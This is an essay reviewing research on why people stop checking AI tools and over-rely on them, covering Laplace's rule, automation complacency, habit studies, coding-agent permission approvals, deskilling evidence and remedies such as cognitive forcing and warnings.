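Suppose a new user has no opinion about a tool, and so treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The user checks *n* answers and finds *k* of them wrong. A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century gives the error rate the user should then expect:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If all *n* answers so far were correct, the user expects the next one to be wrong with probability 1 / (*n* + 2). That is 50% at the start, 8.3% after ten correct answers and 2% after 48. The simulated AI in Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions, so by this rule the radiologists would have expected about one error in 12, but 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

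In the earlier spreadsheet example, checking the formula was worth the effort only if the chance of an error was above 1 in 21 (4.8%). The expected error rate is exactly 1 in 21 after 19 correct answers and falls to 1 in 22 after 20, so the user then stops checking.

Twenty correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that errs 10% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of giving 20 correct answers in a row. If the user's checks catch only 70% of its errors, the user finds an error in only 7% of answers, and the chance of finding none in 20 rises to about 23% (0.93²⁰).

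| True error rate | Chance of finding no error in 20 answers, if checks catch every error | The same, if checks catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 87% |
| 5% | 36% | 49% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% |

A user is right to stop checking when the tool errs 1% of the time. At the higher error rates stopping is a mistake, but people are most likely to make it when it loses them the least time. A user who stops checking loses about six seconds per answer when the tool errs 5% of the time, 2.2 minutes at 10% and 6.4 minutes at 20%.

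Few people expect a new tool to be wrong half the time, so most will stop checking sooner than someone who does. Suppose a colleague's recommendation raises a user's trust in the tool as much as seeing 18 correct answers would. The user then starts out expecting one error in 20, and stops checking after seeing two correct answers.

### Why the user may never find out

A user who stops checking also stops collecting evidence about the tool. Laplace's rule gives early and late errors the same weight, but the user can count only the errors they notice. Suppose a tool errs 10% of the time but happens to give 20 correct answers at the start, so the user stops checking. If it makes a mistake on answer 25, the user accepts it and learns nothing. Had the same mistake come on answer 5, the user would have noticed it and kept checking until at least answer 41.

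Some errors are obvious without a check, such as an absurd total, but this helps less than one might expect. If one in five unchecked errors is obvious, the user of this tool will see one about every 50 answers. Suppose the first appears at answer 70. A user who mistakenly counts 49 unexamined answers as correct because they had no visible problem will now estimate the error rate at 2/72, or 2.8%, and still see no reason to check.

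Too little trust can also perpetuate itself. Someone who distrusts a tool and gives it up after a bad start won't discover that it is better than they thought, as they would if they kept testing it. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the "hot stove effect" in 2001, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

Jones and colleagues found that people learned an advisor's reliability over repeated conversations only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Participants without this feedback mostly had no way to check the advisor. The model above is too optimistic for users in that position because it assumes they could judge whether each of 20 answers was correct.

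### Complacency, first impressions and visible errors

Long before language models existed, aviation researchers worried that people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works, a problem they call automation complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either seven in eight or just over half. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

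After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability had become much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. They caught about a third of them, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose automation varied in reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it well whether or not the reliability varied.

Learning about reliability explains only part of this. People have good reason to watch a system that misses nearly half of all malfunctions, yet they monitored it poorly when its reliability stayed constant. Changes in reliability may have kept the failures noticeable or kept people alert. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who divides their attention sensibly between three tasks will also miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher has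 to show that people checked the system less often than they should have.

People's first experiences with a tool also affect how much they rely on it. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI tool that recognised activities in cooking videos, and varied whether they saw its strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the tool could do. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, suggest that good early results could have the same effect when groups use AI to make sense of large amounts of information, but they did not test this.

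Such an order effect has two possible explanations. People may stop looking after a good start, as in the model, or they may keep looking but interpret what they see later in light of their first impression, which Nourani and her colleagues call anchoring. Showing people the tool's later errors would solve the first problem but might not the second.

Visible errors can also drive people away from a good tool. In five studies published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to stake money on forecasts from either a statistical algorithm or a human. In some studies, the forecasts were of how well business school applicants would do. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The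 researchers called this algorithm aversion.

Cheng and Houben compare this result with a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg and two colleagues, who found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Cheng and Houben infer that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences, as in university admissions, and welcome them when little is at stake, as in predicting which songs will be popular. But Dietvorst's effect also depended on people watching the algorithm err, while Logg's participants mostly had no record of its errors to look at.

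This second difference would explain why complacency and aversion can both occur. People can easily check a forecast against the outcome and see its errors, but an assistant's wrong answer about a contract may go unnoticed for years. We would therefore expect people to abandon tools whose errors are obvious and grow complacent with tools whose errors are hidden, even if the error rates are equal.

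Acceptance does not always grow with experience. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports that experts who received AI advice continuously accepted it less over time, even when their own first answers were wrong. Their acceptance declined less when the AI sometimes withheld its advice. Novices, however, accepted less advice when the AI withheld some of it.

If people become complacent because they never see a tool fail, showing them failures early should help. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process, using an automated aid to diagnose faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses. The people who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had verified least. However, a trial of 24 people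 is too small to show how many wrong decisions such training would prevent.

In the model, a user who meets two errors in ten practice answers during this training expects an error rate of 3/12, or 25%, and would need another 52 correct answers before they stopped checking the spreadsheet formula. The training therefore delays when people stop checking. It would have a permanent effect only if they remembered the errors as a reason to keep checking, rather than just averaging them with later correct answers.

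### What psychologists mean by a habit

*Pro-environmental habits* adopts a common psychological definition of a habit as a tendency to respond automatically to a particular cue, acquired by repeating the response in a stable setting. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers anything people do often. According to *Creatures of habit*, which applies the idea to the work of clinicians, repetition gradually shifts control of behavior from people's beliefs and intentions to cues in their surroundings. For example, drivers fasten their seat belts when they get into a car without weighing the risk of a crash.

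Habits depend on a stable context because the cue has to be the same each time. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* reports that, in two studies of people trying to build new habits, behaviour became more automatic when the context stayed stable. An AI assistant provides a very stable context, with the same window, the same layout and often the same button.

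Habits can also lead people to look for less information, much like a user who stops checking an assistant's answers. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* describes experiments in which people with stronger travel habits asked for less of the available information before choosing how to travel, even in unfamiliar circumstances.

Repetition and speed are not enough to show that a behaviour is a habit, because people can also do something quickly and often for a good reason. The standard test is to change the value of the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then reduce the food's value by letting the rat eat its fill or by making the food nauseating. After moderate training the rat presses less because it no longer wants the food, but after extensive training it keeps pressing.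 The sight of the lever now triggers the action, whatever the rat would gain from it.

Researchers have struggled to show the same thing in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that only one published experiment, with 31 participants, had found that extensive practice made people less sensitive to a changed outcome. They tried five times to produce the effect, twice by repeating that experiment, and failed each time.

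In one of the five experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. About half practised each response twice, and the rest practised it 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. If practice had created a habit, the students who had practised more should have kept pressing the useless pedal more often than the others, but they did not.

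*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports a similar failure in later experiments. Repetition made people's responses feel more automatic to them, but did not make them less sensitive to a change in the outcome. One explanation is that human habits take weeks or months of practice to form, which would make an hour in a laboratory too short.

Evidence of habits in everyday life can have other explanations. In one study, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who rarely did so stopped. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* points out that regular popcorn eaters may feel that a film is incomplete without popcorn, and so still have a reason to eat it. *The evaluation of devaluation* similarly notes that in laboratory studies, some participants who seemed to act from habit still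 found the supposedly worthless reward appealing, so they may have been pursuing something they wanted.

### Whether anyone has tested for a habit of accepting AI answers

No study of AI use appears to have applied this test, but one would not be hard to design. Participants would accept or reject suggestions from a reliable coding assistant for several weeks. The researchers would then tell them that an update had broken its handling of dates, and ask them to repeat the warning in their own words. People who rely on an estimate of the assistant's reliability should begin to check code that involves dates and keep accepting the rest unchecked. People with a habit would keep pressing "Accept" on date code even though they knew about the fault.

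Research on AI often uses the word "habit" for habitual use of a tool, rather than habitual acceptance of its answers. *Applying UTAUT2 model to investigate acceptance of DeepSeek by Chinese university students* is one of many surveys that treat habit as the automatic use of a technology and test whether it predicts people's intention to keep using it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who feel dependent on chatbots, habitual use means frequent use of the chatbot as a necessary resource. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, finds that many studies borrow the framework of behavioural addiction, with signs such as tolerance and withdrawal.

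These studies concern the decision to open the chatbot. Someone may turn to an assistant automatically and still read its answer with care, and a first-time user may accept an answer without checking it. A habit of consulting an assistant gives people more occasions to accept its errors, but it does not prove that acceptance itself has become automatic.

### Approving an agent's actions

The best evidence on repeated acceptance comes from programmers who use AI agents, which write code and take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Many agents ask for permission before each action. Because the requests look much the same and are nearly always harmless, approving them can easily become a habit.

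In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an experiment on permission requests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. While 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task, one request partway through showed them a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that the study was about their approvals. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

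Habit could explain that decline, but so could learning or tiredness. By Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 50 harmless requests should put the probability that the next one is harmful at 1/52, or 1.9%, and may reasonably stop reading. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that human review works badly.

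Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of over-reliance, since most requests are for safe, routine commands and deserve approval. The rejected plans show that the same users do not approve everything. Plans differ each time and may clash with what users want, so users have more reason to disagree with them.

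Experienced Claude Code users let more actions through unreviewed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found in usage logs that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions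 happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

We cannot tell from the logs whether individual users became less careful. People who reach 750 sessions probably trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who gave up after ten. The agent asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people finding a setting they already wanted. The logs also record what people approved, but not which unreviewed actions they should have stopped.

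In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

The people in that 61% review code closely but approve actions without close review, which is easier to explain by what each task demands than by a trait such as need for cognition. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than others did. One would expect the opposite if knowing about failures led people to check. But heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more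 actions, and a single survey cannot show whether heavy use explains the link.

### Twelve weeks of chess

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed the same chess students for 12 weeks and controlled what help they could get. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants were all members of chess clubs with at least a year of training. They practised against a computer opponent on the same app. When a position contained an especially good move, the app alerted everyone without revealing the move, then showed it afterwards to those who had missed it. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the only difference was that half of the students also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

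Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while students without the button improved by 64%. The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, so they got less practice as well as putting in less effort. Asking for help hurt learning when a position was hard but within the student's reach, and made little difference when it was trivial or hopeless. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

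Use of the button grew from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last. One student told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the group with the button picked a version with no tips, which Glessmer interprets as a wish to escape the temptation.

Rising use despite awareness does not meet the test for a habit, which is that the behaviour continues after its outcome has lost its value. The button still revealed the best move and helped students win the game in front of them. They put winning that evening ahead of their goal for the year. The app's design may also explain the rising use. It matched its opponent to each student's level, so if wins with the button counted towards that level, the games would have become harder to win without it.

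The move that the button revealed was also correct, so the students' error was to delegate a task that they needed to do themselves. More skilled players were no better protected against the loss in learning, and more motivated players lost less but still lost some. Glessmer notes that students in both groups, including the one with the button, learned more than club members who had no access to the app.

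*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, finds signs of a similar trade-off outside any experiment. It used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In a related placement test, students also spent less time on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

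In supervised tests, students' odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues call the pattern a population-level sign of cognitive surrender. The steady decline in study time may reflect more AI users in each new class rather than individual students relying on AI more each term.

### What happens when the tool goes away

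People who rely on a tool for long enough may lose some of the skill they need to check it. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

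The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, and the number of examinations also rose over the period, which may have left the doctors busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less thoroughly because they were used to a system that pointed out suspicious spots.

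People can reduce their effort much faster than that. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 participants. Some solved problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions, and others worked without it. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems, which they could skip.

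| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap in solved problems was six points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. Extra skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment, so people who had used the AI also did somewhat worse on the problems they attempted.

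In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result.

Ten to fifteen minutes is too short to form a habit in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people think a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Glessmer offers a simpler explanation. Participants received the same pay regardless of their speed or performance, and the experimenters had encouraged them to use an assistant and then taken it away. Many people would skip a few fractions in that situation without having lost any general willingness to persist. The experimenters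 tested people only once, right afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

A lasting loss of skill would affect over-reliance by making checks less useful. Suppose the spreadsheet user's ability to spot errors falls by a fifth, roughly the relative decline in the colonoscopy study, so that a check catches 56% of errors instead of 70%. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 6%, and the user stops checking a new tool after 15 correct answers instead of 20. As people check less, they get less practice, which further weakens the case for checking. Each step in this cycle is plausible, but no study has yet followed the same users through all of them.

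## What gets people to check

Designers have tried several ways to get users to catch an AI's errors. Some make users work out their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two. Others add warnings or confidence figures to prompt doubt, or place evidence beside the answer so that checking takes less effort. To judge any of these methods, we need to know how it affects people's acceptance of right advice as well as wrong advice.

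### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

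Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing a different one.

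Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave the expected carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour. In one version of this design, they also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same explanation but delayed it:

- **Answer first.** Participants chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
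- **Wait.** Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask for the advice.** The suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
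| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better on those questions than people who had it. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

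The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. A dual-process theorist might expect answering first to work best, because people then have their own answer before they see the advice, while a 30-second wait only gives them time to think of one. The experiment cannot show whether having their own answer, having extra time or having to ask for the advice made the difference.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that it also made people do worse when the AI was right. The averages allow a rough estimate. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the other three-quarters was about

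(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

with plain explanations and

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. The five-point loss could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters more as AI improves. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same effects would change overall accuracy by

0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.6 points.

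Forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time.

### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, though the average ratings show only a mild dislike. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

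The better evidence for the conclusion is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they trusted least, preferred least and found most difficult. They may have disliked the effort, but someone who catches an AI making mistakes also has good reason to trust it less.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median score on a four-item need-for-cognition questionnaire and found that forcing mainly helped those who scored high.

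| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: plain explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: plain explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Identified the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got the full answer right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The difference between the groups is smaller than the conclusion suggests. Both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient, and the high scorers pulled ahead mainly on the full answer. The researchers also tested each group separately, but a significant effect in only one group does not show that the two effects differ.

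People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking trusted and liked the designs that forced them to think less than they did plain explanations, while low scorers rated the two about the same. With plain explanations, high scorers followed wrong advice more often than low scorers, who made more mistakes of their own.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a larger study with a similar result. Researchers at Beijing Normal University studied how 1,000 students dealt with ChatGPT's answers. A general willingness to think hard mattered more than the desire to find out whether the AI's claims on a particular subject were accurate. This supports the idea that disposition matters, but the study did not test forcing. The result also fits poorly with the experiments on reasoning puzzles and skin lesions, in which need for cognition had no clear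 effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

The same article quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects professionals in medicine or law to put up with these obstacles but thinks consumers "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". If Riva is right, a company that adds such obstacles to a consumer product may just lose users to a rival that doesn't.

### Answering first when the AI is right

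Making people answer first could lead them to dig in and ignore good advice, as Küper's dermatologists usually did.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found the opposite with 130 people. Participants solved the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. One group had no AI. A second could consult ChatGPT straight away by clicking any of three ready-made prompts, and a third could try each problem alone before getting the same prompts. ChatGPT's answers were always correct.

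People scored 33% on average without AI, 49% with ChatGPT available from the start and 67% when they had the chance to answer first. The answer-first group scored only 38% before consulting ChatGPT, so they were not much better at the puzzles to begin with. They also used more prompts, 1.33 per person compared with 0.63 in the group that had ChatGPT from the start.

Trying the problem may have shown people that it was hard, which they would have missed if they had simply been given an answer. But they also got a second attempt at each problem, and no group had two attempts without ChatGPT for comparison. Excluding 17 people for inconsistent responses, such as reports of using ChatGPT that did not match their clicks, may also have made the groups less comparable.

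ChatGPT was never wrong in this experiment, so it tests under-reliance. It shows that answering first doesn't necessarily make people reject correct advice, but it leaves open whether answering first protects them from wrong advice. The two groups may have responded so differently because the dermatologists had years of training behind their first answers, whereas few people feel sure of their answer to the Monty Hall problem.

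### Warnings and hints

By 2024, a review of about 50 papers by Microsoft (2024) was already listing explanations, expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing as the emerging remedies for over-reliance on generative AI. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in one experiment. They gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions and two photographs of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans, whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice unaltered, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

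- with a standing warning that encouraged them to verify the answer
- with highlighting on the words that the model was least certain about
- as hints that left out the answer itself.

The remedies reduced over-reliance, but they generally reduced people's use of good advice too. Only the warning made people better at choosing between the advice and their own answer, and only on the LSAT questions. Perhaps a warning helps when people can check the advice, as they can by rereading an LSAT question but can't when estimating the number of jellybeans in a jar. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse opinion of the advice.

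The hints supply some of the reasoning and leave the user to finish it. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles people give to language models, treats implicit answers like these and guiding questions as forms of cognitive forcing. In principle, they make it harder to accept the assistant's answer by default, because there is no finished answer to adopt. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who received hints were better at keeping a correct first answer when the advice was bad, on both tasks. But they needed significantly more time, and the hints did not improve their reliance overall. The experiment did not include an assistant that only asked questions, which might work differently because a question contains less advice to follow.

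Here too, the participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly between the advice and their own answer. It rose more after wrong choices than after right ones. But each task had only two questions, so the results may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

### How blanket scepticism lowers accuracy

A remedy that makes people reject advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, can reduce over-reliance and still make their final answers less accurate. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a user follows 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. When the user rejects the advice, their own answer is right half the time.

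If a warning lowers both rates by 20 points, the user follows 70% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The last column shows a remedy that lowers only the rate for wrong answers.

| | No remedy | Warning | Selective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 90) | 81 | 63 | 81 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 10) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Questions on which the user relies on their own answer | 11 | 31 | 13 |
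| Correct final answers | 86.5 | 78.5 | 87.5 |

With the warning, the user accepts two fewer of the AI's errors but makes ten more of their own, so they end up with eight fewer correct answers. The warning would still look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance, because that rate falls from 80% to 60%. It would be worthwhile only if accepting an AI's error did more than five times as much harm as making one's own. That could be true of some decisions, such as whether to approve a command that might delete a company's files.

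Even the selective remedy adds only one correct answer, because the AI is seldom wrong and users who reject a wrong answer replace it with another wrong one half the time. A remedy that also helped users find the right answer would add more.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure could help users decide which answers to doubt. In Buçinca's experiment, though, adding the AI's confidence to an explanation made no significant difference. In Sunnie Kim's experiment with medical questions, having the AI express doubt in words, in the first person, worked better.

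An AI assistant can also mislead people by expressing doubt. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports an experiment in which people read news headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, people were 9.12% more likely to believe it than people who saw no verdict. They may have taken "unsure" to mean that the story had some truth in it. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled true headlines as false, people were 12.75% less likely to believe them.

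People respond to a confidence figure even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed participants AI verdicts that were right equally often at high and low certainty. They still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A confidence figure therefore helps only if it tracks accuracy.

### Putting the evidence within reach

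Warren and colleagues mainly wanted to know how people use evidence. Vasconcelos's maze experiments showed that an explanation helps only if using it takes less effort than doing the task. Evidence might help more, as long as people can easily access it.

Each of 208 participants assessed eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". They had up to five minutes for each claim. One group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

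| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no significant difference to how they judged either kind. But the explanations led people to open less of the evidence, presumably because they seemed to summarise it. That saves time when an explanation is accurate, but a reader who skips the documents cannot notice when it misreports them.

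Only three of Warren and colleagues' participants opened no evidence, whereas people in Kim's other experiment seldom clicked the links to sources. Opening a document in the same window takes less effort than following a link, but Warren and colleagues' participants were also being paid specifically to assess the AI. Every group had the evidence, so we can't tell how much it reduced over-reliance. "Do more research" was also an easy choice, because participants never had to do the research. They chose it for about 27% of the correct verdicts, which would create a lot of unnecessary work in a newsroom.

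The researchers had removed the sources' names to avoid bias, and participants looked for other signs of quality. Some thought a document more credible because it contained statistics. An assistant that shows evidence could therefore make a weak claim more convincing just by quoting numbers.

### Telling people to verify

Asking users to check answers is the simplest remedy, but it may achieve little if the tool gives them no good way to check. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, told all 96 student participants to check relevant claims while solving a problem about the rules for returning online purchases. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. One group could use only ChatGPT, another only a search engine, and a third both.

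| | ChatGPT only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to cross-check a claim | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Copied AI text directly | 43.8% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Revised their answer | 31.3% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Time on the two tasks, in minutes | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |

Students who had only ChatGPT trusted their tool the most and checked the least, despite being told to verify. Those who also had a search engine checked about three times as often and took less than three minutes longer. This suggests that telling people to verify works better when checking is easy.

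Part of the gap comes from the tools themselves. Students in the ChatGPT-only group could not open outside websites, so the researchers counted asking ChatGPT for a second source as an attempt to cross-check. They also could not look at source information when ChatGPT showed none. The researchers told every group to verify, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the instruction had.

Students with both tools also scored highest on a similar problem straight afterwards, with 87.0 points compared with 77.0 for those with only ChatGPT. But they still had their tools, and the score included marks for source quality, which favoured students who could search the web. Ma and colleagues did not measure how often students accepted wrong answers. More checking probably helps, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether it would reduce acceptance of wrong advice, right advice or both.

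### When the novelty has gone

These experiments show what people do in a single session, which lasted about 15 minutes in Buçinca's and about half an hour in Warren's. A forcing step works partly by interrupting what people would otherwise do automatically, and after a few weeks the interruption may become routine. A user who has to enter an answer before seeing the AI's can type the first thing that comes to mind, or something meaningless.

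*Who Does What?* cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and links this to "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. Permission requests also make programmers stop and decide, but in Anthropic's experiment, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more requests. An answer-first step might stay effective for longer than a request for approval because users have to produce an answer instead of just clicking, but this is a guess.

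Teaching people about the tool may have a more lasting effect than only interrupting them. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective about which answers they accepted when they were given both feedback and pay, and operators checked an aid more after training in which it failed. But people may also forget what they learn this way.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the final decision. Communications of the ACM describes a system from the same Harvard group that asks users probe questions to gauge how much they will rely on the AI, and intervenes more where needed, for example by revealing information step by step. Using forcing rarely would keep it noticeable and spare users the effort on easy questions. It should also raise accuracy, on a rough estimate from the meal experiment, if designers reserve it for answers with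 more than about a one-in-five chance of being wrong. They would need a reliable way to identify those answers, and errors the AI makes with high confidence would still get through.

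## Rival explanations and the standing of dual-process theory

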